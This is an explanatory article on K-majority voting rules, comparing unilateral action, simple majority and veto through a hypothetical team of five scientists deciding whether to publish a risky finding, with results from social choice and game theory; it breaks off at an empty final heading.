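# K-majority voting rules and the incentives they give, compared with unilateral action and veto

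## What is a K-majority rule, and how do unilateral action and veto fit in?

A K-majority rule is a voting rule for a group deciding whether to act. Each of the group's N members votes for or against action, and the group acts if and only if at least K of them vote for it. K can be any whole number from 1 to N. Under the unilateral rule, K = 1, so one vote in favour is enough for the group to act. Under the unanimity rule, or veto rule, K = N, so one vote against is enough to stop it. Ordinary majority voting uses a value of K between these two.

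Legislatures and courts use several values of K. Goodin and List (2003) note in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that the US Congress can declare war by a majority vote of both houses but needs two thirds to override a president's veto, and that the Senate needs three fifths to close a debate. Criminal juries convict unanimously or nearly so, and in England ten of twelve jurors are enough.

A higher K makes action harder. Members also respond to the rule, even if the group chose K only to make action harder or easier. The choice of K can change how a member votes on given evidence, whether she gathers or shares evidence, and whether she holds out for payment before she agrees. Social choice theorists mostly take the votes as given and study which rules satisfy which principles, while game theorists study which votes people have reason to cast.

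### Five scientists and a risky finding

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical team of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally produce an airborne strain. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the team want to keep it secret, but one member disagrees and reveals it at a conference.

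If a team of five such scientists votes on whether to publish or withhold a finding, their votes can fall in 32 ways, and K determines how many of those lead to publication.

| K | Votes needed to publish | Votes needed to block | Vote patterns that lead to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 31 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

At K = 1, any scientist who favours publication can publish. This rule holds by default, without anyone adopting it, wherever every member has the finding and is free to post it. At K = 2, a scientist needs one ally, which guards against a single member's misjudgement, though two members can still override the other three. K = 3 is a simple majority. K = 4 is a two-thirds majority in a group of five, since two thirds of five is a little over three. At K = 5, every scientist has a veto.

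Scientists sometimes vote on such questions. In late 2011 a US advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended withholding key details of two studies on H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. The board feared that someone could use the data to make and release a dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. It reviewed revised versions in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) record a unanimous vote for releasing Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote for releasing the data, methods and conclusions of Ron Fouchier's paper after further revision. With 18 votes cast, Kawaoka's paper would have passed at any K, and Fouchier's only if K was 12 or lower.

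The phrase "with 18 votes cast" leaves unclear whether the rule requires a majority of those voting or of all members. Vermeule (2005) argues in *Absolute Voting Rules* that a voting rule is incomplete until it specifies what the majority is a majority of. Suppose two of the five scientists vote to publish, one votes against, and two stay away. Publication then has the support of a majority of those voting, but not of all members. A K-majority rule counts votes against the full membership, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

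This family of rules has different names in different literatures. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) calls it the symmetric majority game with quota k and notes that theorists usually assume k is above n/2, so that two separate groups can't both have enough votes to win. That assumption excludes K = 1 and the other values below a majority, which Vermeule calls submajority rules. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) calls the family "voting by quotas" and allows any quota from 1 to n. It also allows a different quota for each item put to a vote. For example, the five scientists could require two votes to announce that the finding exists and four to release the method.

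### A veto is unilateral action for the other side

Suppose K = 4 and some of the five want to keep the finding back. Two votes against are enough to block publication, because they leave at most three in favour. In general, if B members vote against, at most N − B can vote in favour, and action fails when N − B is smaller than K. The smallest group that can block therefore has N − K + 1 members, so a K rule for action is an (N − K + 1) rule for inaction.

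When K = N, that expression equals 1, so any one scientist can bring about "withhold" alone. This is a veto, and it works like the unilateral rule (K = 1), under which any one scientist can bring about "publish" alone.

*The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) gives the general version. Every yes-or-no voting rule has a dual, under which a group wins exactly when the people outside it would lose under the original rule. The groups that win under the dual are those that can block under the original. If members have different weights, a lemma in *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) shows that the dual of a rule with quota q and total weight T has quota T − q + 1. With N members of weight 1 each, a quota of K gives N − K + 1 again, and taking the dual a second time gives K.

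Valentiner and Volić call a member a vetoer if no group can win without that member, and a passer if every group that includes that member wins. Everyone is a vetoer under unanimity and a passer under the unilateral rule. Their example of an institution that fits both rules is the American jury, which needs all its members to win if "winning" means conviction, but only one if it means preventing conviction.

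Bostrom and colleagues rely on this duality when they treat lone action and lone obstruction as one problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning members can act on her own estimate, the group acts too often. They write that the case where any one member can spoil an initiative is formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed".

The duality also limits what a choice of K can achieve. The smallest group that can force publication has K members and the smallest that can prevent it has N − K + 1, so the two sizes always add up to N + 1. For the five scientists, the sum is 6. If two of them can block publication, it takes four to publish, and no value of K requires a large group for both. A choice of K can therefore protect a minority against one outcome only by making the other easier to impose. Goodin and List prove more generally that, under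 any rule that never ties except on an evenly split vote, the sizes of the smallest group that can veto action and the smallest group that can veto inaction add up to at least N.

All of this concerns how votes are counted, and the consequences of acting and not acting need not be symmetric. For example, scientists who withhold a finding can vote again next year, but they can't take it back once they publish it.

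### Two meanings of "symmetric"

Writers on voting use the word "symmetric" for two unrelated properties. Valentiner and Volić mean that every member has the same weight, while Goodin and List mean that the rule holds both options to the same standard. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, uses the standard terms "anonymous" and "neutral", which avoid this confusion. A rule is anonymous if the outcome doesn't depend on who cast which vote, and neutral if the outcome doesn't depend on how the options are labeled.

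Every K-majority rule is anonymous, meaning that it treats all voters alike, because it only counts votes. Most aren't neutral, because they require more votes for one option than for the other. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, four of the five scientists must agree to publish the finding, while two are enough to withhold it.

A weighted vote can instead be neutral between the options but not anonymous. For example, the head of the laboratory could have three votes and the other four scientists one each, with four of the seven votes needed to publish. The dual quota is 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, so blocking also takes four votes, and the head needs one ally to do either. The other four scientists together can publish or block without her.

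Members with unequal weights can still have equal power. In an example from Valentiner and Volić, three members hold 4, 3 and 2 votes and the quota is 5. Any two of them reach the quota and none reaches it alone, so the rule works the same as an ordinary two-out-of-three majority.

A K-majority rule is neutral only if publishing and blocking take the same number of votes, so K = N − K + 1, which gives K = (N + 1)/2. This is a whole number only when N is odd, as with the five scientists, where K = 3. Simple majority with an odd number of members is therefore the only K-majority rule that is both anonymous and neutral.

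If six scientists split three to three, K = 3 leads to publication and K = 4 to withholding, so each rule favours one option. Miller shows that this problem is not limited to K-majority rules, because any anonymous and neutral rule produces a tie when an even number of voters divide equally. Real groups resolve such ties by letting the status quo win, which violates neutrality, or by giving the chair a casting vote, which violates anonymity.

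Goodin and List describe a rule outside the K-majority family, under which a group demands the same special majority for either option and leaves the matter open when neither reaches it. Four of the five scientists could then settle on either publication or permanent secrecy, and a three-two vote would decide nothing. But the finding remains unpublished while the matter is open, so in cases like this one a formally neutral rule still favours whatever happens while the group waits.

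### What members want, know and plan

To predict how members will vote, game theorists have to specify what the members want. Under common values, all five scientists want the finding published if it does more good than harm and withheld otherwise, and they disagree only because they have different information. Under private values, members gain or lose differently, and each knows her own stake. If one scientist needs the paper for a promotion and another fears losing her laboratory's licence, they could agree on every fact and still vote against each other. Many real votes mix the two, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest vetoes in the UN Security Council do.

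A signal is a member's private, fallible evidence about whether action is good or bad. In *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1999) use a jury in which each juror independently gets a signal of guilt with probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 if the defendant is innocent. With the same probabilities in the laboratory, each scientist's own reading of the risks is right four times out of five.

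A scientist wants the group to publish a finding when p, the probability that publication is good, exceeds her evidence threshold, q. The threshold reflects how bad she considers each of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that publishing a harmful finding causes a loss of q and withholding a beneficial one causes a loss of 1 − q. The expected loss is then (1 − p)q from publishing and p(1 − q) from withholding, and the first is smaller exactly when p is greater than q. A scientist with a threshold of 0.9 therefore regards wrongly publishing a finding as nine times as bad as wrongly withholding one.

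A strategy specifies how a member will vote after each signal she might receive. Informative voting is the strategy of voting for action exactly when one's own signal favours it. Strategic voting means casting the vote that gives the best expected result, given how the others vote. The two can coincide, but they don't have to.

Members' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when no member could do better by changing hers alone. This is a weak test. Suppose K = 3 and all five scientists vote against publication whatever their signals. No single scientist can change the result, so none gains by switching, and their strategies are a Nash equilibrium even if publication would be beneficial. At K = 1, the same strategies may not be an equilibrium, because a scientist with a favourable signal can publish alone. She learns nothing from the silence of colleagues who would have stayed silent whatever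 their signals. As *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out, she will publish if her own signal puts her above her threshold.

### When one vote decides

That example depends on whether a member is pivotal, meaning that her vote can change the outcome. She is pivotal when exactly K − 1 of the others vote for action, because the group then acts only if she votes yes.

Another way to find the deciding member is to line the scientists up from the most favourable signal to the least. If all of them vote yes above the same cut-off, the group publishes exactly when the K-th signal in the line is above it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) build their analysis on this fact in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*. At K = 1 the most optimistic scientist decides, at K = 5 the most pessimistic, and at K = 3 the one in the middle.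 Di Tillio and colleagues note that, in a group of fixed size, it is rare for the signal at one place in the line to be always more informative than the signal at the next. Whether K or K + 1 serves the group better usually depends on how it weighs the two kinds of error.

The chance of being pivotal is easy to calculate if each of the other N − 1 members votes yes with probability r, independently of the rest. Pick K − 1 particular colleagues. The probability that they all vote yes while the remaining N − K vote no is r^(K−1) × (1 − r)^(N−K). There are C(N − 1, K − 1) ways to pick them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. So:

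Chance of being pivotal = C(N − 1, K − 1) × r^(K−1) × (1 − r)^(N−K)

If r = 1/2 for the five scientists, each pattern of votes by a scientist's four colleagues has probability 1/16. At K = 5 she is pivotal only if all four vote yes, and at K = 1 only if all four vote no, so her chance of being pivotal is 1/16 in both cases. At K = 3 she is pivotal only if they split two-two, which can happen in six ways, so her chance is 6/16.

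If the others lean heavily towards publication, with r = 0.9, the chance at K = 3 drops to about 0.05 because a two-two split becomes rare. At K = 5, the veto rule, it rises to about 0.66, so each scientist's vote will probably be decisive. At K = 1 her vote almost never matters, since someone else will nearly always have published already. If r is 0.1 instead, the figures for K = 1 and K = 5 swap.

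| K | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 | 0.2056 |
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.0036 | 0.2176 |
| 3 | 0.3750 | 0.0486 | 0.1536 |
| 4 | 0.2500 | 0.2916 | 0.2176 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.6561 | 0.2056 |

Each column adds up to 1 because, however the other four scientists vote, the fifth is pivotal at exactly one value of K, which is one more than their number of yes votes. Changing K therefore changes the situations in which her vote matters, but can't make it matter more in every situation.

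The last column drops the assumption that the votes are independent, which is hard to defend when five people study the same finding. Suppose publication is as likely to be good as bad, each scientist's signal is right with probability 0.8, and everyone votes informatively. Then r is 0.8 if publication is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and a scientist's overall chance of being pivotal is the average of her chances in the two cases. Simple majority gave her the best chance at r = 0.5, but here it gives her the worst. Under the veto and unilateral rules, her chance also differs greatly between the two cases, which the averages don't show. Under the veto rule she is pivotal with probability 0.41 if publication is good and 0.0016 if it is bad, and under the unilateral rule these probabilities are reversed.

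## Which rules do the axioms of social choice theory single out?

When the number of members is odd, simple majority is the only K-majority rule that treats all members alike and both options alike. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved a stronger result. Among all possible rules for choosing between two options, including rules that don't simply count votes, simple majority is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

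- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible pattern of votes. The result may be a tie.
- Anonymity: only the number of votes on each side matters.
- Neutrality: if every member reverses her vote, the result reverses too, and a tie stays a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and a member switches her vote to it, that option wins outright.

To prove this for the five scientists, suppose all five vote. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for publication matters, and universal domain means that each number from 0 to 5 has a result. If two votes led to publication, three would lead to withholding by neutrality, so one scientist's switch to publication would make it lose. Positive responsiveness rules this out. If two votes led to a tie, three would too by neutrality, but positive responsiveness requires a switch to publication to break a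 tie. Two votes must therefore lead to withholding, and three to publication. By positive responsiveness, four and five votes also lead to publication, and none and one lead to withholding, which is the K = 3 rule.

May also allowed for indifferent members. Hansen (2009) gives the proof for that case in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of slides on the theorem. If equal numbers favour each option, reversing every vote leaves the totals unchanged but must also reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. One more vote for either side then makes that side win. Simple majority here means a majority of those who vote, so it can differ from K = 3 when someone abstains.

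Hansen also shows that none of the axioms is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three. Requiring a two-thirds majority breaks only neutrality, and giving one member a second vote breaks only anonymity. A rule that declares a tie unless the vote is unanimous breaks only positive responsiveness.

Democratic theorists often cite the theorem as an argument for majority rule. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, defend the axioms for ordinary elections but accept that a group may have good reason to relax them, for example in some jury decisions. The scientists may have such a reason too. If they think wrongly publishing a finding is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, they have no reason to want a neutral rule.

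### What remains without neutrality

For five scientists, a rule without ties assigns "publish" or "withhold" to each of the 32 possible patterns of votes, so there are 2^32 such rules, or about 4.3 billion. If a rule must be anonymous, only the number of yes votes matters. That number has six possible values, so 2^6 = 64 rules remain.

We can also require monotonicity, a weaker form of positive responsiveness, under which an extra vote for publication never turns publication into withholding. If some number of yes votes leads to publication, every larger number does too, so each rule is defined by K, the smallest number that is enough. This leaves seven rules: the K-majority rules for K = 1 to 5, "always publish" (K = 0) and "never publish" (K = 6). Adding neutrality would leave only K = 3.

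Goodin and List prove the general version for any number of members. They also allow ties, in which case a rule has two cut-offs, and any result between them is a tie.

A group that accepts anonymity and monotonicity and wants a definite answer therefore only has to decide how strongly to favour inaction. The axioms don't settle this choice, so the group needs a view of what is at stake or another kind of argument, such as Rae and Taylor's, which compares a member's chances of getting her way under different rules.

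### Honest voting with two options

Suppose values are private, so that learning how her colleagues voted would not change a scientist's mind. An honest vote is then a vote for the outcome she prefers. Let j be the number of yes votes among her four colleagues.

- If j is K or more, the group publishes whatever she does.
- If j is K − 2 or less, the group withholds whatever she does.
- If j is exactly K − 1, a yes leads to publication and a no to withholding, so she gets what she wants by voting honestly.

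Honest voting is therefore a weakly dominant strategy for the voter. It never gives her a worse result than the opposite vote, whatever the others do, and it gives her a better one when her vote is pivotal. The proof works for every K from 1 to N, because K affects how often she is pivotal but not which vote is better for her when she is.

A group of scientists also can't misvote together in a way that benefits every member. To change the outcome from withholding to publication, the group would need more yes votes, which could come only from members who would vote no if they were honest. Those members prefer withholding, so they would be worse off.

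The converse also holds. Suppose an anonymous rule is not monotone, so that for some j the group publishes with j yes votes and withholds with j + 1. When exactly j + 1 scientists want publication, any one of them can get it by voting no. An anonymous rule under which no one ever gains by voting falsely must therefore be monotone, which leaves only the K-majority rules and the two constant ones. The economist Hervé Moulin published this result in 1983, as Gallo (2024) reports in *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*.

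More rules qualify if members can be indifferent. *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao, 2020) counts 2^(N+1) rules for N members, or 64 for five scientists. In one example, a group of 11 changes the status quo if at least five members want to, or if two to four want to and fewer than seven object.

So if the scientists know what they want, the unilateral, majority and veto rules give them the same incentive to vote honestly. The rules can differ in this respect only if one of four assumptions fails:

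- Members know their own preferences. If a scientist is unsure whether publication would do good, her colleagues' votes could tell her something that changes what she wants.
- Voting is free. Suppose publication is worth 100 to a scientist, attending the vote costs her 1, and each of the other four votes yes with probability 0.9. Her vote is then worth about 66 to her at K = 5 and 0.01 at K = 1, so under the unilateral rule she stays at home. An opponent of publication can stay at home under any K, because an absence counts as a no.
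- Nobody pays for votes. A large enough payment can make it worthwhile to vote for the outcome one likes less, and K determines how many votes a buyer needs.
- There are only two options.

### Cycles among three or more options

Suppose the scientists can also publish their conclusions without the method. One of them thinks this partial publication would be the worst choice, because it would reveal that the strain is possible without helping anyone defend against it. The five rank the options as follows:

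| Scientists | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Full publication | Partial publication | Withholding |
| Two | Partial publication | Withholding | Full publication |
| One | Withholding | Full publication | Partial publication |

Full publication beats partial publication by three votes to two, partial publication beats withholding by four to one, and withholding beats full publication by three to two. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. This is a voting cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

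A higher K can prevent cycles. One option beats another if at least K members prefer it. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) proved that with N members and m options, an unbeaten option exists for every possible set of member rankings if and only if K is greater than N(m − 1)/m. In the same year, the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura published a more general theorem that also covers rules that give members unequal power.

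A cycle through m options is impossible if K > N(m − 1)/m, which is the same as m(N − K) < N. Each of the m comparisons in a cycle needs at least K supporters, so at most N − K members can object to it. If m(N − K) is less than N, at least one member objects to none of the comparisons. She would have to prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third and so on, and then the last to the first, which is impossible for anyone who can rank the options. If m(N − K) is N or more, a cycle can occur. The members can be divided into m camps of at most N − K each, with each camp ranking the options so that it objects to only one comparison, a different one for each camp. Every comparison then has at least K supporters.

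For the five scientists, the bound is 2.5 with two options, 3.33 with three, 3.75 with four and 4 with five. K = 3 is therefore safe only for two options, and K = 4 is safe for up to four. K = 5 is safe for any number of options, since the bound never reaches 5.

K = 1 and K = 2 can produce a tie even with two options if the same quota applies to both. If two scientists want to publish and three don't, each side has the two votes it needs. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines quota rules this way and treats the case as a tie. The unilateral rule avoids such ties because its quota applies only to publication, which nobody can undo once it happens.

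A K high enough to prevent cycles can also leave a group unable to decide between some options. In the example, at K = 4 partial publication still beats withholding, but neither form of publication beats the other, so a group that starts by withholding moves to partial publication and stays there. At K = 5 no option beats any other, so the group keeps whichever it started with.

Greenberg's theorem also covers options that vary by degree, such as the length of a delay. If members' preferences are continuous and convex (a compromise is never worse than both of the options it lies between), K must exceed N × d/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions. Five scientists who choose only the length of a delay can use K = 3, but they need K = 4 if they also choose how much detail to release.

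Many sets of rankings produce no cycles under majority rule. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, cite recent French presidential elections, in which they think nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last. They asked which rule gives consistent results for the widest range of rankings. They required the rule to be anonymous and neutral, to respect unanimous preferences, and to give a transitive group ranking in almost all cases. (A transitive ranking places A above C whenever it places A above B and B above C.) Simple majority rule meets these requirements wherever any other rule does, and also in some cases where the other rule fails.

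Dasgupta and Maskin then replaced neutrality with the weaker requirement that the choice between two options depend only on how members rank those two. The best rule became unanimity with an order of precedence, under which the option earlier in a fixed order stands unless everyone prefers the later one. The test therefore favours simple majority only if a group insists on neutrality, and otherwise favours giving each member a veto. But the test measures only consistency, which is easy to achieve for a group that almost never changes anything.

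### Misreporting with three or more options

A group with three options also needs a procedure for choosing among them, and honest voting is no longer always best for the voter. Under plurality rule, each scientist votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Goodin and List show that this is the only rule that satisfies a suitable extension of May's axioms when each ballot holds a single vote. If everyone votes honestly, given the rankings in the table, full and partial publication tie at two votes each. The fifth scientist can break the tie by voting for full publication, her second choice.

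Requiring unanimity doesn't remove the problem. Suppose four scientists rank full publication first, partial second and withholding third, while the fifth swaps the first two. At K = 5 they vote first on replacing withholding with partial publication, and then on replacing the result with full publication. If everyone votes honestly, partial publication passes and the fifth scientist then vetoes full publication. But if one of the other four vetoes partial publication, even though she prefers it to withholding, the second vote is between full publication and withholding. All five then vote for full publication, her first choice.

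The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that the difficulty is general. If a rule has no random element, can produce three or more different results, and lets members rank the options in any order, then either one member dictates the result or in some situations a member does better by misreporting her ranking. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) point out in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that no anonymous rule of this kind can therefore be safe from misreporting. They add that if members value money in a suitably simple way, a group can avoid the problem by designing payments that make honest reports the best strategy.

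### Honest reports on a line

The other way out is to restrict which preferences members can have. Suppose the scientists have agreed to publish and only have to choose a delay. Each has an ideal delay and likes other delays less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are single-peaked. The ideal delays are 0, 2, 6, 12 and 24 months.

If the group took the average of its members' ideal delays, 8.8 months, the most cautious scientist could get her 24 months by claiming to want 100. If the group instead publishes as soon as K members think the delay has been long enough, it waits for the K-th shortest ideal delay, which is zero at K = 1, six months at K = 3 and 24 months at K = 5. At K = 3, the scientist who wants 12 months would like a longer delay than six, but reporting any figure above six leaves the result unchanged, and reporting a figure below six shortens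 the delay. The scientist who wants six months already has her ideal. The same reasoning shows that nobody gains from a false report at any K.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies all the rules that are anonymous, use only members' ideal points and never reward a false report. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) gives the exact statement, which is that each such rule adds N + 1 fixed ballots to the members' N ballots and takes the median of them all. Five scientists would add six fixed ballots and take the sixth-shortest of the 11 delays. To get the K-th shortest ideal delay, they would place 6 − K of the fixed ballots at the shortest possible delay and K at the longest.

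The fixed ballots can also lie between the extremes. If the group wants to rule out results that everyone would agree to change, N − 1 fixed ballots are enough. If the five scientists put all four fixed ballots at six months, the delay is six months unless all five want a shorter one or all five want a longer one.

These results depend on the shape of members' preferences. A scientist might prefer publishing at once, ahead of her rivals, or much later, when a vaccine exists, to publishing at any date in between. Gallo notes that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns if members may have any preferences of this kind as well as any single-peaked ones.

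### Preferences that depend on other people's evidence

All these results take members' preferences as given before the vote. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this approach with the study of votes in which people's preferences depend on facts they can't observe directly. The five scientists are in that position if they share values but none is sure whether publication would do more good than harm.

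The proof that honest voting is dominant then fails in the pivotal case, because it assumes that a scientist already knows which outcome she prefers. If her colleagues' votes reflect their signals, the fact that she is pivotal is evidence about the finding. At K = 5, she is pivotal only if all four colleagues had favourable signals, and at K = 1, only if none did. She might want publication in the first case and oppose it in the second, even if her own signal is the same in both. Han and colleagues credit David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks with showing that informative voting, in which members vote according to their signals, can therefore fail to be a Nash equilibrium, even when there are only two options and all members want the same thing.

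## Which K would a member choose before knowing her own stake?

Under private values, a scientist who knows her stake will usually prefer whichever K favours her side. Suppose instead that the five scientists choose a rule when their laboratory opens, before it has found anything. Each expects that publishing some findings will help her career and publishing others will hurt it, but she can't predict how often she will be on each side. All five then face the same choice, so they have reason to agree on one K.

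### External costs and decision costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions") that a member should choose the K that minimises the sum of two costs.

External costs, the costs that other people's decisions impose on a member, are highest at K = 1. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, anyone in a town can order road repairs funded by a property tax. If 100 taxpayers share the bill equally, each has reason to order any repair that is worth more to her than a hundredth of its cost, so the town spends far too much on roads. External costs fall as K rises and reach zero at K = N, because each member can then veto anything that would harm her.

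Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise with K, most steeply near K = N. At a low K, if one member demands too much for her support, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they need everyone, so each member has reason to bargain hard.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational member would always choose unanimity if decision costs were negligible. The winners from a worthwhile change could compensate the losers, so a veto would stop only changes that harm the losers more than they benefit the winners. Decision costs are therefore the only reason to accept a lower K, and *The Costs of Decision-Making* adds that scholars had tended to overlook them.

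Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different values of K for different decisions, with near-unanimity for those that could take away a member's property. They find nothing special about simple majority, since there is no obvious reason for either cost to jump at the halfway point.

The political economist Dennis Mueller later proposed such a reason, according to *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan 2013). If K is half of N or less, a group can pass a measure and then pass its repeal, which wastes time. But this can happen only if the same quota applies to both decisions. For example, four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case, and the other five can't cancel that decision.

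Dougherty and colleagues also tested the shape of the external cost curve by simulating votes among 100 people. A group of 35 tended to lose from the proposal, another 35 tended to gain as much, and the remaining 30 broke even on average. A typical member's external cost stayed roughly level up to K = 45, fell steeply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero at every higher K. A member who expected to be in the losing group faced larger external costs, but these disappeared at about the same K. So even without decision costs, unanimity was no better than many lower values of K. External costs were this low mainly because the proposal almost never passed at these values.

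External costs can also rise with K if a group votes on a series of proposals, each better for most members and worse for a minority than the one before. A low K lets an early, milder version pass, while a middling K lets through only a later version that harms the minority more.

### The rule that most often gives a member her way

If the winners can't compensate the losers, a veto also hurts a member when her colleagues use it to block action she wants. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) asked which K makes it least likely that a member will either be denied action she wants or face action she opposes. He assumed that members care equally strongly about every issue, and that each is as likely to favour action as to oppose it, independently of the others.

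Under these assumptions, a scientist gets her way whenever she is pivotal and half the time when she isn't. At K = 3 she is pivotal with probability 6/16, so she gets her way with probability 6/16 + 5/16 = 11/16. The table also shows the case where each member favours action with probability r = 0.9.

| K | Chance of getting her way, r = 0.5 | Chance of getting her way, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.900 |
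| 2 | 0.625 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.902 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.887 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.690 |

Simple majority is best in both columns, but when most members usually favour action, the unilateral rule does almost as well and the veto rule does much worse.

Taylor (1969) proved Rae's result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. The main idea is that if j of the N members favour action, acting gives j of them their way and not acting gives the other N − j theirs. Simple majority always satisfies the larger side, so no other rule can satisfy more members on average. If a member is equally likely to be in anyone's position, her chance of getting her way equals the average share of members who get theirs. With an even number of members, K = N/2 and K = N/2 + 1 are equally good, because they differ only when the vote is evenly split.

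This argument doesn't require independent votes or 50-50 odds. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) note in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that it works for any pattern of correlation as long as all stakes are the same size. May's theorem assumes neutrality, meaning equal treatment of the two options, whereas here neutrality follows from the equal stakes.

A more general theorem covers members whose stakes predictably differ. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) credits it to Rae, Taylor and the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Suppose each member's chance of getting her way is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added up. A majority rule that gives the members' votes those same weights makes this sum as large as possible, whatever the probabilities of the different vote patterns. If the head of the laboratory always has three times as much at stake as each of her colleagues, the group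 does best by giving her three votes and each colleague one.

Even with equal stakes, some members can do better by voting as a bloc. Rae points out that three members of a committee of five can agree to decide each issue by majority among themselves and then all vote the same way. This raises each one's chance of getting her way from 11/16 to 12/16. The two members outside the bloc no longer affect the result, so each one's chance falls to 8/16, and the average for the whole committee also falls.

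### When losers lose more than winners gain

Suppose each member who benefits from action gains G and each member it harms loses L. If j members are in favour, action changes the group's total welfare by jG − (N − j)L. This is positive when

j > N × L/(G + L)

The best K is the smallest whole number above this bound. If the bound is itself a whole number, acting and not acting are equally good when exactly that many members are in favour, so the group can also set K at the bound. Members are in the same position when they choose the rule, so the K with the highest expected total also gives each of them the highest expected payoff. For the five scientists:

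| Size of L | Best K |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.25G | 1 |
| 0.25G to 0.67G | 2 |
| 0.67G to 1.5G | 3 |
| 1.5G to 4G | 4 |
| More than 4G | 5 |

If L = G, for example, the bound is 2.5 and the best K is 3. If L = 3G, the bound is 3.75 and the best K is 4. A veto is best only if one member's loss outweighs the gains of all the others, so L must exceed (N − 1)G. In a group of 20, a loser would have to lose more than 19 times what a winner gains. The unilateral rule is best only if L is less than G/(N − 1).

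Malyshev proved in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (2019) that the formula also holds when gains and losses vary in size. G is then the average gain among winners and L the average loss among losers. The proof assumes that members' stakes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that each member votes for whatever benefits her.

The formula doesn't include the probability of losing. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017) explain that this is because the vote itself shows how many people lose, so the rule only has to specify what to do for each number. In their example, each of five people gains €2 with probability 2/3 or loses €5 with probability 1/3. The bound is 5 × 5/7, or about 3.6, so K should be 4. At K = 3, a proposal could pass that gained three winners €6 in total but cost two losers €10. The group's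 expected total gain is €2.30 at K = 4, compared with €1.32 at K = 5 and €0.99 at K = 3. The group has an expected loss of €0.82 at K = 2 and €1.56 at K = 1.

A group can therefore lose money from a series of votes even if a majority gains each time. Chebotarev, Malyshev and colleagues call this the "pit of losses" in *The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (2018). They modelled a group that votes on random proposals, with each member's gain or loss drawn from a normal distribution. If the mean is negative, winners tend to gain less than losers lose, so proposals that pass narrowly usually reduce the group's total. With 21 voters and simple majority, the group loses on average once the mean is about a quarter of a standard deviation below zero.

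The best threshold in this model is 50% when the mean is zero, 61% when it is half a standard deviation below zero, and 71% when it is a full standard deviation below. For 21 voters, these correspond to K = 11, 13 and 15. In the last case, the exact choice of K hardly matters because almost nothing passes.

Simple majority also does badly when proposals are good on average, because it often blocks changes whose supporters would gain more than their opponents would lose. Chebotarev (2024), in *Majority voting is not good for heaven or hell, with mirrored performance*, showed that the two problems are symmetric. For 21 voters, accepting every proposal without a vote is better than simple majority if the mean is more than 0.254 standard deviations above zero, and rejecting every proposal is better if the mean is more than 0.254 standard deviations below zero.

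The best K doesn't always rise as proposals get worse. Malyshev found that for one family of distributions in which extreme gains and losses are relatively common, the best threshold falls slightly as the mean drops just below zero. The best K depends only on the ratio of winners' average gain to losers' average loss, and in that range, when the mean is lower, the remaining winners gain more on average and the losers lose less.

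### When the minority cares more

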